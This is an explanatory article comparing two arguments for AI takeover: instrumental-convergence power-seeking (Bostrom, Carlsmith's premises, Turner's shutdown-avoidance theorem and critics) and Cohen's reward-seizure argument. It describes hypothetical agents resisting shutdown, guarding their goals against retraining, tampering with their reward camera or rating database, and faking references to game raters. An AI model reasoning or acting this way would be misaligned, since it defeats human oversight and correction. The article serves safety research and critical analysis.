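# Reward Seizure and Generic Power-Seeking: Two Arguments for AI Takeover Compared

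## Reward, goals and planning horizons

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems permanently end human control over the future. AI safety researchers have made two arguments that a sufficiently advanced AI agent, meaning a system that acts on its surroundings to pursue goals, would attempt one.

The generic power-seeking argument starts from the premise that money, computing hardware, influence and staying switched on help with almost any goal. An agent whose goal differs from what humans want therefore has a reason to seek them and to stop humans from interfering. Supporters of the argument call this pattern instrumental convergence and pair it with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

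The reward-seizure argument depends on reinforcement learning, a training method in which developers adjust a system so that it collects more of a number called the reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) concluded in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent may decide that what matters is the sending of the reward, and so has an incentive to intervene in it. After taking over the process that delivers its reward, the agent would defend that process against anyone able to interrupt it, including humans.

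The two arguments are compatible, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, make both. The dispute is over how much each must assume. The generic argument must assume that training leaves the agent with a wrong goal, and that this goal makes great power worth gaining despite the harm to humans. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, contends that the argument's leading defences do not establish these assumptions. The reward-seizure argument seems to need less, because it starts from a specific goal, reward. Critics reply that an agent trained on reward may not pursue it, and that both arguments assume an agent that plans coherently over long periods.

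### Learning from reward

The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* traces the problem that reinforcement learning addresses to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how a doctor with two untested treatments should assign them to successive patients to cure the most people. The doctor can find out which treatment works only by using them. In modern terms, each choice of treatment is an action and each cure is a reward.

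Suppose an assistant answers questions from the public, and a human rater gives it a score between 0 and 1 at the end of each conversation. The assistant's observations are the words it receives, its actions are the words it sends back, and its reward is the score. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, which in a modern system is a neural network. Training searches through possible policies by shifting the network toward behaviour that scored well and away from behaviour that scored badly. Human ratings take time, so developers often train a second network to predict the score a person would give and use that prediction as the reward.

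A policy need not involve much planning. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a chess network that proposes a move instantly, with any planning implicit in what it has learned. They contrast it with a chess program that searches explicitly through a tree of possible continuations.

How much the agent can observe also matters. In the standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, the agent observes the complete state of its environment. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a common relaxation in which the agent receives only an observation instead of the state. The assistant is similarly limited, because it sees the conversation and the score but can't directly observe why the rater gave that score. The rater may give high scores to correct answers, or to answers that look correct to the rater. If the rater has not yet been fooled, the past scores fit both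 explanations.

### The discount factor and the horizon

What the assistant does today can affect its scores next month, so the theory needs a rule for adding up rewards over time. The usual quantity is the return, a discounted sum of future rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the reward from the next conversation, R₂ the reward from the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and each further step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by γ. If every reward equals 1 and γ is below 1, the sum is 1/(1 − γ). This roughly measures the horizon, which is how far into the future outcomes still carry weight. The horizon is about 10 conversations when γ is 0.9 and about 100 when γ is 0.99.

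Suppose the assistant's ordinary answers score 0.8 every time. It could instead start a project that earns nothing for 20 conversations and a perfect 1 in every conversation after that. Ordinary work has a return of 0.8/(1 − γ), and the project has a return of γ²⁰/(1 − γ).

| γ | Rough horizon (conversations) | Return from ordinary work | Return from the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 1.2 |
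| 0.99 | 100 | 80 | 81.8 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 800 | 980 |

The project comes out ahead only when γ is above roughly 0.989, even though the scores on offer and the assistant's abilities are the same in every row. A takeover would resemble this project, with the drawbacks and risks early and the benefits late, so the planning horizon matters to both arguments. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that the incentive to deceive humans and thwart their control arises for long-term planning agents more generally, not only for those built with reinforcement learning.

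Training also divides experience into episodes. An episode is a finite run of steps over which training adds up the rewards, and it may hold one reward or many. For the assistant, an episode is one conversation. The rater gives the whole conversation a single score at the end, and training uses that score to reinforce or discourage every message in it. If developers credit each conversation only with its own score, rewards from later conversations have no effect on how the current one is reinforced, as though γ between conversations were 0. Training then doesn't push the assistant toward the 20-conversation project, however capable it becomes. Other set-ups use much longer episodes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) leaves out the discount factor and has the agent maximize the plain sum of rewards over an episode that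 is finite but may be very long.

γ and episode length describe what training favours. They don't determine how far ahead the trained system plans, because a system trained on short episodes could still learn a goal with no time limit.

### Three meanings of "the goal"

"The goal" of an AI system can mean three different things. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes the task that designers want done, the proxy objective they specify so that the system can learn the task, and what the system actually does. The assistant's designers want true and useful answers, and the reward signal is the rater's score. The trained assistant might pursue either of those, or something that merely accompanied high scores during training, such as sounding confident.

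Terminology varies across the literature. Everitt and colleagues distinguish intended reward, which reflects what the designers wanted, from observed reward, which the agent receives. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contrasts an "intended objective" with a "behavioral objective", but its intended objective is the reward used in training, so the contrast doesn't capture any difference between that reward and what the designers wanted.

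It is hard to determine what goal a trained system pursues. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) uses a weak standard, on which behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well. The system need not represent the goal internally or desire it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses a stronger standard for reward-seeking. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour.

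A model can score well without meeting that stronger standard. Two assistants could give the same correct answers and receive the same ratings, though one has learned to answer correctly and the other works out what the rater will approve of, which is correct answers. Only the second is a reward-seeker, a trained system that chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward. The two can't be told apart by their ratings alone, and much of the disagreement over the reward-seizure argument is about which kind training tends to produce.

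A further distinction, between final and instrumental goals, applies to all three meanings. A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants as a means to something else. Everitt and colleagues give a causal test for instrumental goals when the final goal is reward. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. If the assistant's final goal is high ratings, flattering the rater can be an instrumental goal. High ratings can also be the instrumental goal. An assistant whose final goal was to spread some political view might seek high ratings for a time, because low ratings would lead its developers to retrain it. Højmark and colleagues count both assistants as reward-seekers, and both would adjust their answers to the rater's tastes as long as the rater is watching.

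### How the intention, the reward and the behaviour come apart

Specification gaming, which many authors call reward hacking, means scoring well on the objective as written while missing what its designers meant. If raters never check references, an AI assistant can raise its scores by inventing convincing ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar case, an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them but no better at answering correctly.

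Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is flawless. The system learns a goal that fits the training data but differs from the intended goal in new situations. Suppose every user in the assistant's training held true beliefs. Agreeing with the user and telling the truth would have earned the same scores, and the assistant might have learned to agree. Nobody would notice until the assistant talked to a user with a false belief.

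Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated 3D world that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the new bot just as skilfully and accumulated negative reward, even though its observations included its past reward. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. They do not count this second case as goal misgeneralization, because the agent had lost its competence. The first result counts against the assumption that training an agent on reward makes it pursue reward, but the evidence is limited because this agent was far simpler than the ones the reward-seizure argument is about.

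The length of an episode can have a similar effect. In a small grid world from the same paper, an agent gained reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. Shields protected the agent but gave no reward. Monsters were almost always present during its 25-step training episodes. When it was run for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly as intended.

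Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering as inappropriate influence by the agent on the reward process, and they exclude gaming of the reward function. By this definition, an assistant that breaks into the database and writes a 1 in every row is tampering with the rating, while one that invents references is only gaming it. An agent can also tamper through people. It might influence the human feedback that developers use to train the scoring program, which is feedback tampering, or it might alter the transcript that the rater reads, so that an honest rater scores a conversation that never took place.

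Wireheading is an older word for the most direct kind of tampering, in which the agent alters the program that computes its reward, or that program's output. The word alludes to experiments from the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains, to the point of neglecting food and sleep. Researchers use the word loosely. Cohen and colleagues (2022) apply it to any intervention by an agent in the provision of its own reward, while *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treats reward hacking as a generalization of wireheading. One of that paper's examples, a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it finds no mess and so disables its own vision, is a borderline case of wireheading.

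Researchers disagree about how to classify tampering, which matters for comparing the two arguments. Everitt and colleagues treat it as a problem with the training objective: the reward process fails to make the intended task the best way to earn reward. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a kind of goal misgeneralization, since the designers wanted the system to learn the task and it learned to target the reward mechanism. Yet they also argue that tampering is the correct way to generalize from the rewards the agent received. Both descriptions can be true because the agent is being judged against different goals. The assistant in the database has learned the wrong lesson by its designers' standards, even though it has found the best available policy according to the reward signal.

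### What counts as a takeover

If an assistant gave itself perfect scores for a weekend before an engineer noticed and restored the database, it would have tampered with its reward without taking over. A takeover requires humans to lose control permanently, so that no engineer could undo the tampering.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts a distinction between passive loss of control, where people hand over important decisions because of competitive pressure or trust in AI systems, and active loss of control, where AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. Both takeover arguments concern active loss of control that no human intended.

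A takeover also doesn't have to leave an AI system in charge of the world. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that enough disruption can make humans lose control without an AI gaining it. An assistant that cared only about its scores would need humans to be permanently unable to change the scores or switch it off, but it would not need to govern anyone.

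## The argument that almost any goal leads to seeking power

The generic power-seeking argument goes back to two papers that predate today's language models. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special precautions. The robot would do this without being programmed to, because it can't win games while switched off and can examine more positions with more computers. Omohundro called such behaviours drives and described them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *The Veto Variable*).

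In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated the argument as two general theses. The orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It counters the reassuring idea that a machine clever enough to threaten humanity would also be clever enough to see that its goal was foolish or wrong. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of a program whose goal is to lose at chess. More intelligence would make it better at losing, but it would not start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, even after learning what people mean by "good".

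The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible in principle, so it removes one reason to expect good goals but gives no reason to expect bad ones. High intelligence and particular goals might still tend to go together in practice, a point Carlsmith credits to the philosopher David Chalmers. Developers also try to give their systems good goals, and the thesis includes no estimate of how often they will fail.

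In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents would probably pursue some of the same means, because those means help with a wide range of final goals. He listed survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. The least obvious of these is keeping one's goals unchanged. A machine whose goal is for there to be many paperclips has a reason to stop engineers from reprogramming it to aim for few, because the change would probably lead to fewer paperclips.

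Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the concept of power plays little explicit role in either of these early papers. Later authors used "power" as a collective name for the things on Bostrom's list, since each increases what an agent can bring about.

Carlsmith points to a simple case of convergence in an OpenAI experiment, which trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. Hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and seekers for seeing them, and neither team was rewarded for touching the objects. The hiders learned to lock blocks in place as barricades. When the seekers learned to use a ramp to climb over, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it in their room. The experiment is good evidence that agents will learn to control whatever affects their success, but weak evidence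 about takeover. Nobody was trying to discourage the agents from controlling the objects, and Carlsmith suspects the researchers designed the setting to see whether tool use would emerge.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, to lay out the whole argument and assign a probability to each step. The report concerns what he calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. "Advanced" means they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. "Planning" means they make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. "Strategically aware" means that model is accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining power over humans.

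| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
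| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith warned that the figures were unstable. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for each premise. When he joined the AI company Anthropic in late 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was substantially more worried about existential risk from misalignment than what he took to be the median view there.

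The numbers are more useful for locating disagreements than for forecasting. The first two premises are predictions about technology and demand, and Carlsmith invites readers who expect faster progress to substitute their own figures. In a 2025 essay, he judged that existing AI agents already meet many of the planning and motivation conditions for dangerous power-seeking. Treating the first two premises as certain and keeping his other 2021 figures gives an overall probability of about 10%. Most of the remaining doubt is then about whether systems will seek power and whether humans will stop them.

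Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth premises. Carlsmith's version starts with a system that already plans in pursuit of a faulty objective and understands what power could do for it. He expects such a system, by default, to seek power in at least some of the circumstances it could encounter, though he treats this as an empirical generalization with possible exceptions. Suppose designers want an AI system that runs an electrical grid to supply two towns, but during storms it supplies only one. This fault is harmful, but it threatens human control only if the system also, for example, hacks into extra computers to plan its deliveries or resists engineers who try to take it off the grid.

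The system might never do either. Training might have discouraged it from considering such plans. Carlsmith regards this as possible but delicate, because the system would have to use a detailed model of the world to pursue its faulty objective while consistently overlooking one of the most useful things in that model. Alternatively, extra power might not advance the faulty objective.

Critics also object that most humans don't seem to seek much power. Carlsmith replies that people do seek power when it is easy to get. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. He thinks human restraint is due in large part to circumstances such as laws, roughly equal abilities and poor odds of success, which an AI system far more capable than humans might not face. He grants that restraint also comes from ethics,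 which developers could try to instil in AI systems.

### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to replace examples like these with a proof. They used Markov decision processes, in which a reward function assigns a number to every state and the agent acts to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function represents the agent's final goal. The model has no separate reward signal for the agent to tamper with.

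A small example shows how the theorem works. An agent can either shut down permanently or enter a hallway, from which it can go into any of three rooms and stay there forever. Since nobody knows the agent's goal, we draw a reward for each state independently from one continuous distribution. We also assume that the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, so only where it ends up matters.

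The agent can end up in shutdown or in one of the three rooms beyond the hallway. Each of these four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, so an agent that acts optimally avoids shutdown with probability 3/4. With n rooms the probability is n/(n + 1), which is 99% for 99 rooms. This holds even if the agent places no value on survival, because shutdown is only one outcome and the hallway leads to several.

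The theorem does not require rewards to be drawn independently. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. They prove that if the agent could stay forever in at least one state other than shutdown, then for any starting reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown as favour choosing it. An agent whose goal ranks shutdown highest will still shut itself down every time.

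Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect reward from that point on:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the largest return available from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer influence it. E is the average over possible reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. If each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws. Power in this sense means having good options, and doesn't require power over humans, since the example contains none.

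The planning horizon affects the result. With γ at 0, the agent compares shutdown only with the hallway, and each is equally likely to have the higher reward, so it avoids shutdown half the time. For uniform rewards, the probability of avoiding shutdown is 1/2 + γ/4, which approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1. The rooms are only two steps away, so even a fairly impatient agent shows most of the tendency to avoid shutdown. The rewards of a takeover would come much later, so seeking one would require a γ much closer to 1.

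The theorem assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy in a finite, fully observed environment. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, but they expect their main conclusions to generalize. A chapter of Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) instead considered an agent that learns some goal compatible with its training. Clark reports that they argued such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is mathematical, and they did not test it on a trained system.

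A further assumption is harder to relax. Turning the theorem into a prediction requires a probability distribution over the goals that agents will actually have. Counting every rearrangement equally amounts to assuming that developers' efforts make no difference to which states get which rewards. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard to find. They offer the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at other agents' expense as a conjecture, and say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower others.

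### From useful power to catastrophic power

Thorstad argues that defenders of the argument conflate three claims of very different strength. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that the agents would pursue them to such a degree that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. The argument for takeover needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but in his definition of convergence, Bostrom infers only Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization.

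Thorstad illustrates the gap with his own case. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, so Goal Realization holds, and he works for a salary to get it, so Goal Pursuit holds too. But neither claim establishes how far he would go to get more. He would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. For an agent that maximizes reward, the corresponding question is how much power it would need to secure that reward.

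Defenders usually fill the gap by arguing that a misaligned agent would lack the values that restrain Thorstad. He answers that slight misalignment isn't enough. An AI system that valued people drinking green tea a little too much would be misaligned but probably harmless. Catastrophe requires an agent that assigns far too little disvalue to human disempowerment (he calls this "catastrophic underweighting") or that could value feasible progress on some goal enough to outweigh the harm ("rapid swamping").

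Thorstad doubts that training will produce goals as bad as that. A standard illustration is Stuart Russell's story of a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone alive tumours so that it can test treatments. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, it refused on moral grounds. The reply shows that a language model can understand an instruction as intended, which undermines the idea that a machine would follow orders literally. It is much weaker evidence about what the model would do as an agent with real opportunities, since a model can describe a moral reason correctly without that reason guiding its plans. Thorstad has a stronger argument that known examples of goal misgeneralization, many of which involve very simple agents, fall far short of the degree of misalignment that the power-seeking argument requires.

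He also objects to using the theorem to close the gap. Resistance to shutdown explains why humans might fail to stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but it does not show that the agent would try. The count of outcomes also depends on how the modeller divides them up. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. In the hallway example, this could mean replacing shutdown with nine states in which the agent only counts sheep. By the same reasoning as before, the best of the 12 outcomes now lies in Dreamland three times in four. So if the theorem predicts that agents will resist shutdown, it also predicts that they will choose to enter Dreamland.

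A defender can reply that the nine states are really alike, and that an agent with a goal such as curing a disease would find all of them useless. This is plausible, but it relies on knowing something about the agent's goals, and the theorem was supposed to work without such knowledge. Thorstad makes a similar point about rearranged rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The reverse assignment is mathematically just as simple, but his upbringing was never likely to produce it. The theorem does not model training, so it cannot be used to judge whether training an AI system is likely to produce such a reversal.

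Carlsmith concedes part of this in a 2025 essay. He writes that his earlier work left instrumental convergence "too amorphous", because an agent with some incentive to seek power may have stronger incentives not to. He now compares the agent's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. The comparison depends on how much the agent would value the power it gained, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, how much it objects to what it would have to do along the way, and how satisfied it would be if it cooperated instead.

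If a superintelligent system could take over very easily and by many routes, most of these considerations would matter much less. Failure would be unlikely, and the agent could probably find a route that avoided the acts it objected to. Even a modest benefit from ruling the world could then be enough to motivate a takeover. Where takeover is difficult, Carlsmith thinks the argument needs much more detail about the agent's options and motives.

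Carlsmith's point that takeover could be easy doesn't fully answer Thorstad, whose example already assumed that he would get away with robbing the bank. An agent can look for a route to takeover that involves no lying or killing, but every route disempowers humans. An agent that objects strongly enough to disempowering humans has a reason to refuse, however easy takeover becomes. Carlsmith's reply therefore lowers the degree of misalignment that the argument requires, but the argument still requires some.

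### How much convergence is there?

Some critics accept the method of drawing goals at random but question how strong the resulting tendency is. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that randomly drawn desires make certain choices more likely but do not guarantee them. He finds a bias toward preserving one's desires and another toward choices that leave more options open later, but none toward survival. Clark reports that Gallow would not give better than even odds that such an agent will promote its own survival. Drawing on Gallow, Thorstad adds that a preference for open options may not favour disempowering humans, because a world with fewer agents to interact with may offer fewer options.

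The 3/4 in the hallway example is higher than these even odds because the example treats shutdown as a single outcome. After an agent shuts down, the world can still turn out in many ways, some of which may serve the agent's goals well. Counting those outcomes separately would shrink the advantage of staying on.

Clark replies that the argument does not need to assume that goals are random. For any goal that takes time and requires the agent to keep working on it, shutting the agent down early makes success less likely. He concedes that this shows the agent has an incentive to avoid shutdown but not how strong that incentive is, so it does not predict what the agent will do.

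Tarsney finds more truth in convergence than Gallow or Thorstad does. He considers agents that maximize expected utility, where utility measures how much an agent values each final outcome. He assigns the utilities at random under weak conditions, chiefly that no outcome is favoured in advance, and measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes it could bring about. If one option makes available every distribution that another does and some more, an agent with random utilities is more likely to choose the first. If the first option widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

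This approach supports a preference for survival without counting outcomes. Tarsney suggests that an agent that stays on could usually bring about the same result as being shut down by doing nothing, so staying on leaves it with at least as wide a range of possible outcomes. Gallow has warned that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney accepts that his basic results are elementary, but points out that they also imply that agents may give something up or take risks to gain power.

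Real choices usually involve giving up some options to gain others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. With the first option, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. With the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 has an expected value of 1 with the first option and 5/6 with the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 has an expected value of 1/3 with the first and 1/2 with the second. Which option gives an agent more useful power therefore depends on how many of the outcomes it values.

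The difficulty largely disappears near absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation is better for an expected utility maximizer, whatever its goal. Tarsney concludes that convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of coming close to absolute power. Even these agents might not seek it if they had to give up a lot to get it or if their prospects were already good. He thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence in a world of many competing powers, where nobody can expect to dominate.

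An agent can have absolute power without disempowering others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings, but would each accept any other suggestion, so each has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer to one another, so the argument for takeover still depends on the agent having the wrong goal. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have goals close to random.

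### What the argument must assume about learned goals

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates the claim that some capable systems will develop misaligned goals from the claim that those systems will seek power to achieve them. Both claims depend on what training produces. The generic argument requires an agent that can plan and carry out a takeover and whose goals meet certain conditions. The reward-seizure argument depends on many of the same conditions.

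1. The agent cares, at least in part, about what happens in the world as a result of its actions, and this concern guides its plans. An agent that cared only about following certain rules of conduct would not have the usual reason to seek power.
2. Its goals differ from what humans want, and power that humans did not intend it to have would advance them. A fault like the grid system's neglect of one town may not meet this condition.
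3. Its goals give weight to outcomes far enough in the future for the agent to gain power and then use it. Carlsmith's example of a goal that fails this condition is finishing a coding task within ten minutes, which may leave no time to hack into more computers.
4. The agent values what it would gain from a takeover more than everything that counts against one, including the risk of failure, any concern for humans, any aversion to seizing power, and what it could achieve by cooperating. Thorstad's objection is mainly that nobody has established this condition.
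5. Developers fail to train these goals out of the agent, or to detect them, before it has an opportunity to act on them.

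## The argument that maximizing reward leads to seizing its source

The generic argument depends on the assumption that training leaves an agent with a wrong goal, while the reward-seizure argument is meant to explain where a wrong goal would come from, even if the designers could measure exactly what they want. Michael Cohen, who led the 2022 article with Hutter and Osborne, restated and defended its assumptions in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He also explained the reasoning step by step on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

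The argument is about an agent that learns how its actions affect its rewards, plans far ahead, and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Cohen also assumes that the agent is capable enough to take over the world if it tried. He does not think human-level AI would be an existential danger, except by helping people build something more advanced.

### The magic box

Designers who want an AI system to improve the world would normally have to reward it using an imperfect measure, such as economic output or how satisfied people say they are. If the result were bad, a critic could blame the measure. Cohen rules this out by imagining a magic box whose screen always correctly shows how good the world is, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means as good as it could be.

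To get the number to the agent, the designers point a camera at the box, and a program reads the digits in the image and sends the result to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn which actions raise the reward, because nobody can write down how the real world works the way a programmer can write down the rules of chess.

An alternative is to type in an instruction such as "make the world better." Cohen said in the interview that he had seen no convincing way to turn such a sentence into a program that chooses actions as its author intended, though he did not claim it was impossible. Language models now routinely follow typed instructions, but developers train them to do so partly with rewards, which raises the same question of what they learned to pursue.

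After a while the agent has a long record of actions and rewards, and at least two hypotheses explain it. The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees. (Cohen adapted the terms from a philosophical puzzle about why a thought is about a distant object rather than a nearer link in the chain of causes that produced it.) An agent that believed the distal hypothesis would try to improve the world. It might still seek power to secure the result, but by stipulation the result would be good. An agent that believed the proximal hypothesis would only need to control what the camera sees.

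| Situation | Box | Camera | Reward if distal | Reward if proximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of the box | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paper marked "1" in front of the camera | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

The agent's past consists entirely of situations like the first row. By Bayes' rule, new evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses as follows:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if proximal) / (probability of the evidence if distal)

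Whenever the camera has a clear view, both hypotheses predict the reward equally well, so the fraction equals 1 and even ten million such observations do not change the odds.

The agent can test the two hypotheses with a piece of paper. It writes a 1 on the paper and holds it in front of the camera. The program reads the 1 and the agent receives a reward of 1, although the distal hypothesis predicted 0.6. Any test in which the number on the box differs from the number the camera captures will count against the distal hypothesis, because the reward always comes through the camera.

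Cohen mentions a third hypothesis, that the reward equals the number that travels down a wire after the program has read the digits. The paper gives no way to distinguish this hypothesis from the one about the camera, but an agent that believed either would have a reason to tamper.

The argument also works without the box. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the research for a general audience, describes an agent that receives reward when its camera detects a smiling human. The agent tests the proximal hypothesis by gluing a photograph of a smiling person onto the camera.

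The designers could hold up the paper themselves during training and mark those rewards as false. Cohen considers a button that they press whenever a reward shouldn't count. The proximal hypothesis would then be that the reward equals what the camera sees as long as nobody is pressing the button. This is slightly more complicated, but it still fits everything the agent has observed. Cohen thinks that many such measures might eventually make the proximal hypothesis so complicated that the agent ignores it, and he would like researchers to find out whether they do.

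This is also why he dislikes calling the problem "specification gaming", which suggests that designers could avoid it by specifying the reward more carefully. The magic box already specifies the reward perfectly, but any reward has to reach the agent through some physical process, and the agent can interfere with that process.

### When the test is worth running

An agent might think of the proximal hypothesis and still not bother to test it. Suppose that ordinary work earns 0.6 per step, that a test uses up one step and so costs 0.6, and that an agent that confirmed the proximal hypothesis could then get 1 per step. If the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of p and cares equally about the next N steps, the test is worth running when

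p × 0.4 × N > 0.6

The agent needs to care about more than 150 steps if p is 1%, and more than 1.5 billion if p is one in a billion. The calculation ignores the difficulty of keeping the reward at 1, but it shows how the agent's horizon, its initial beliefs and the reward it gives up to run the test determine whether it runs it. In Cohen's own example of a test not worth running, the agent thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards.

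### The six assumptions

Cohen's first four assumptions concern how the agent comes to test and adopt the proximal hypothesis, and the last two concern its conflict with humans.

| Assumption | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as humans do | It thinks of the proximal hypothesis, since humans have |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the costs and benefits of learning | It runs a test that is worth running |
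| 3. It has no large initial bias against the proximal hypothesis and in favour of the distal one | It takes the proximal hypothesis seriously enough to test |
| 4. A test costs little according to both hypotheses | It finds out that the reward follows the camera |
| 5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably manage it | Some plan would give it secure control of the reward |
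| 6. An advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win | Humans fail to stop the plan |

To defend the first assumption, Cohen imagines an agent that keeps encountering new video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to spend its first few attempts working out what earns points, as a human player would. He argues that an agent that learned this strategy in games would try it elsewhere and discover that it works there too. So Cohen takes the assumption to include more than its wording suggests, namely that the agent is deliberately trying to get reward. Turner and Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, dispute that training on reward produces such an agent.

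The second assumption has exceptions that Cohen helped find. He designed a pessimistic agent that considers many models of the world and judges each plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible model predicts. For an untried plan, such as covering the camera, some model will predict a low reward, so the agent won't try it. Developers might also create exceptions by accident. When they train language models on reward, they often penalize a model for straying far from its earlier imitation of human writing, which discourages plans that are obviously unlike a human's. Because this penalty limits what the system can achieve, Cohen expects developers to relax it as reinforcement learning improves.

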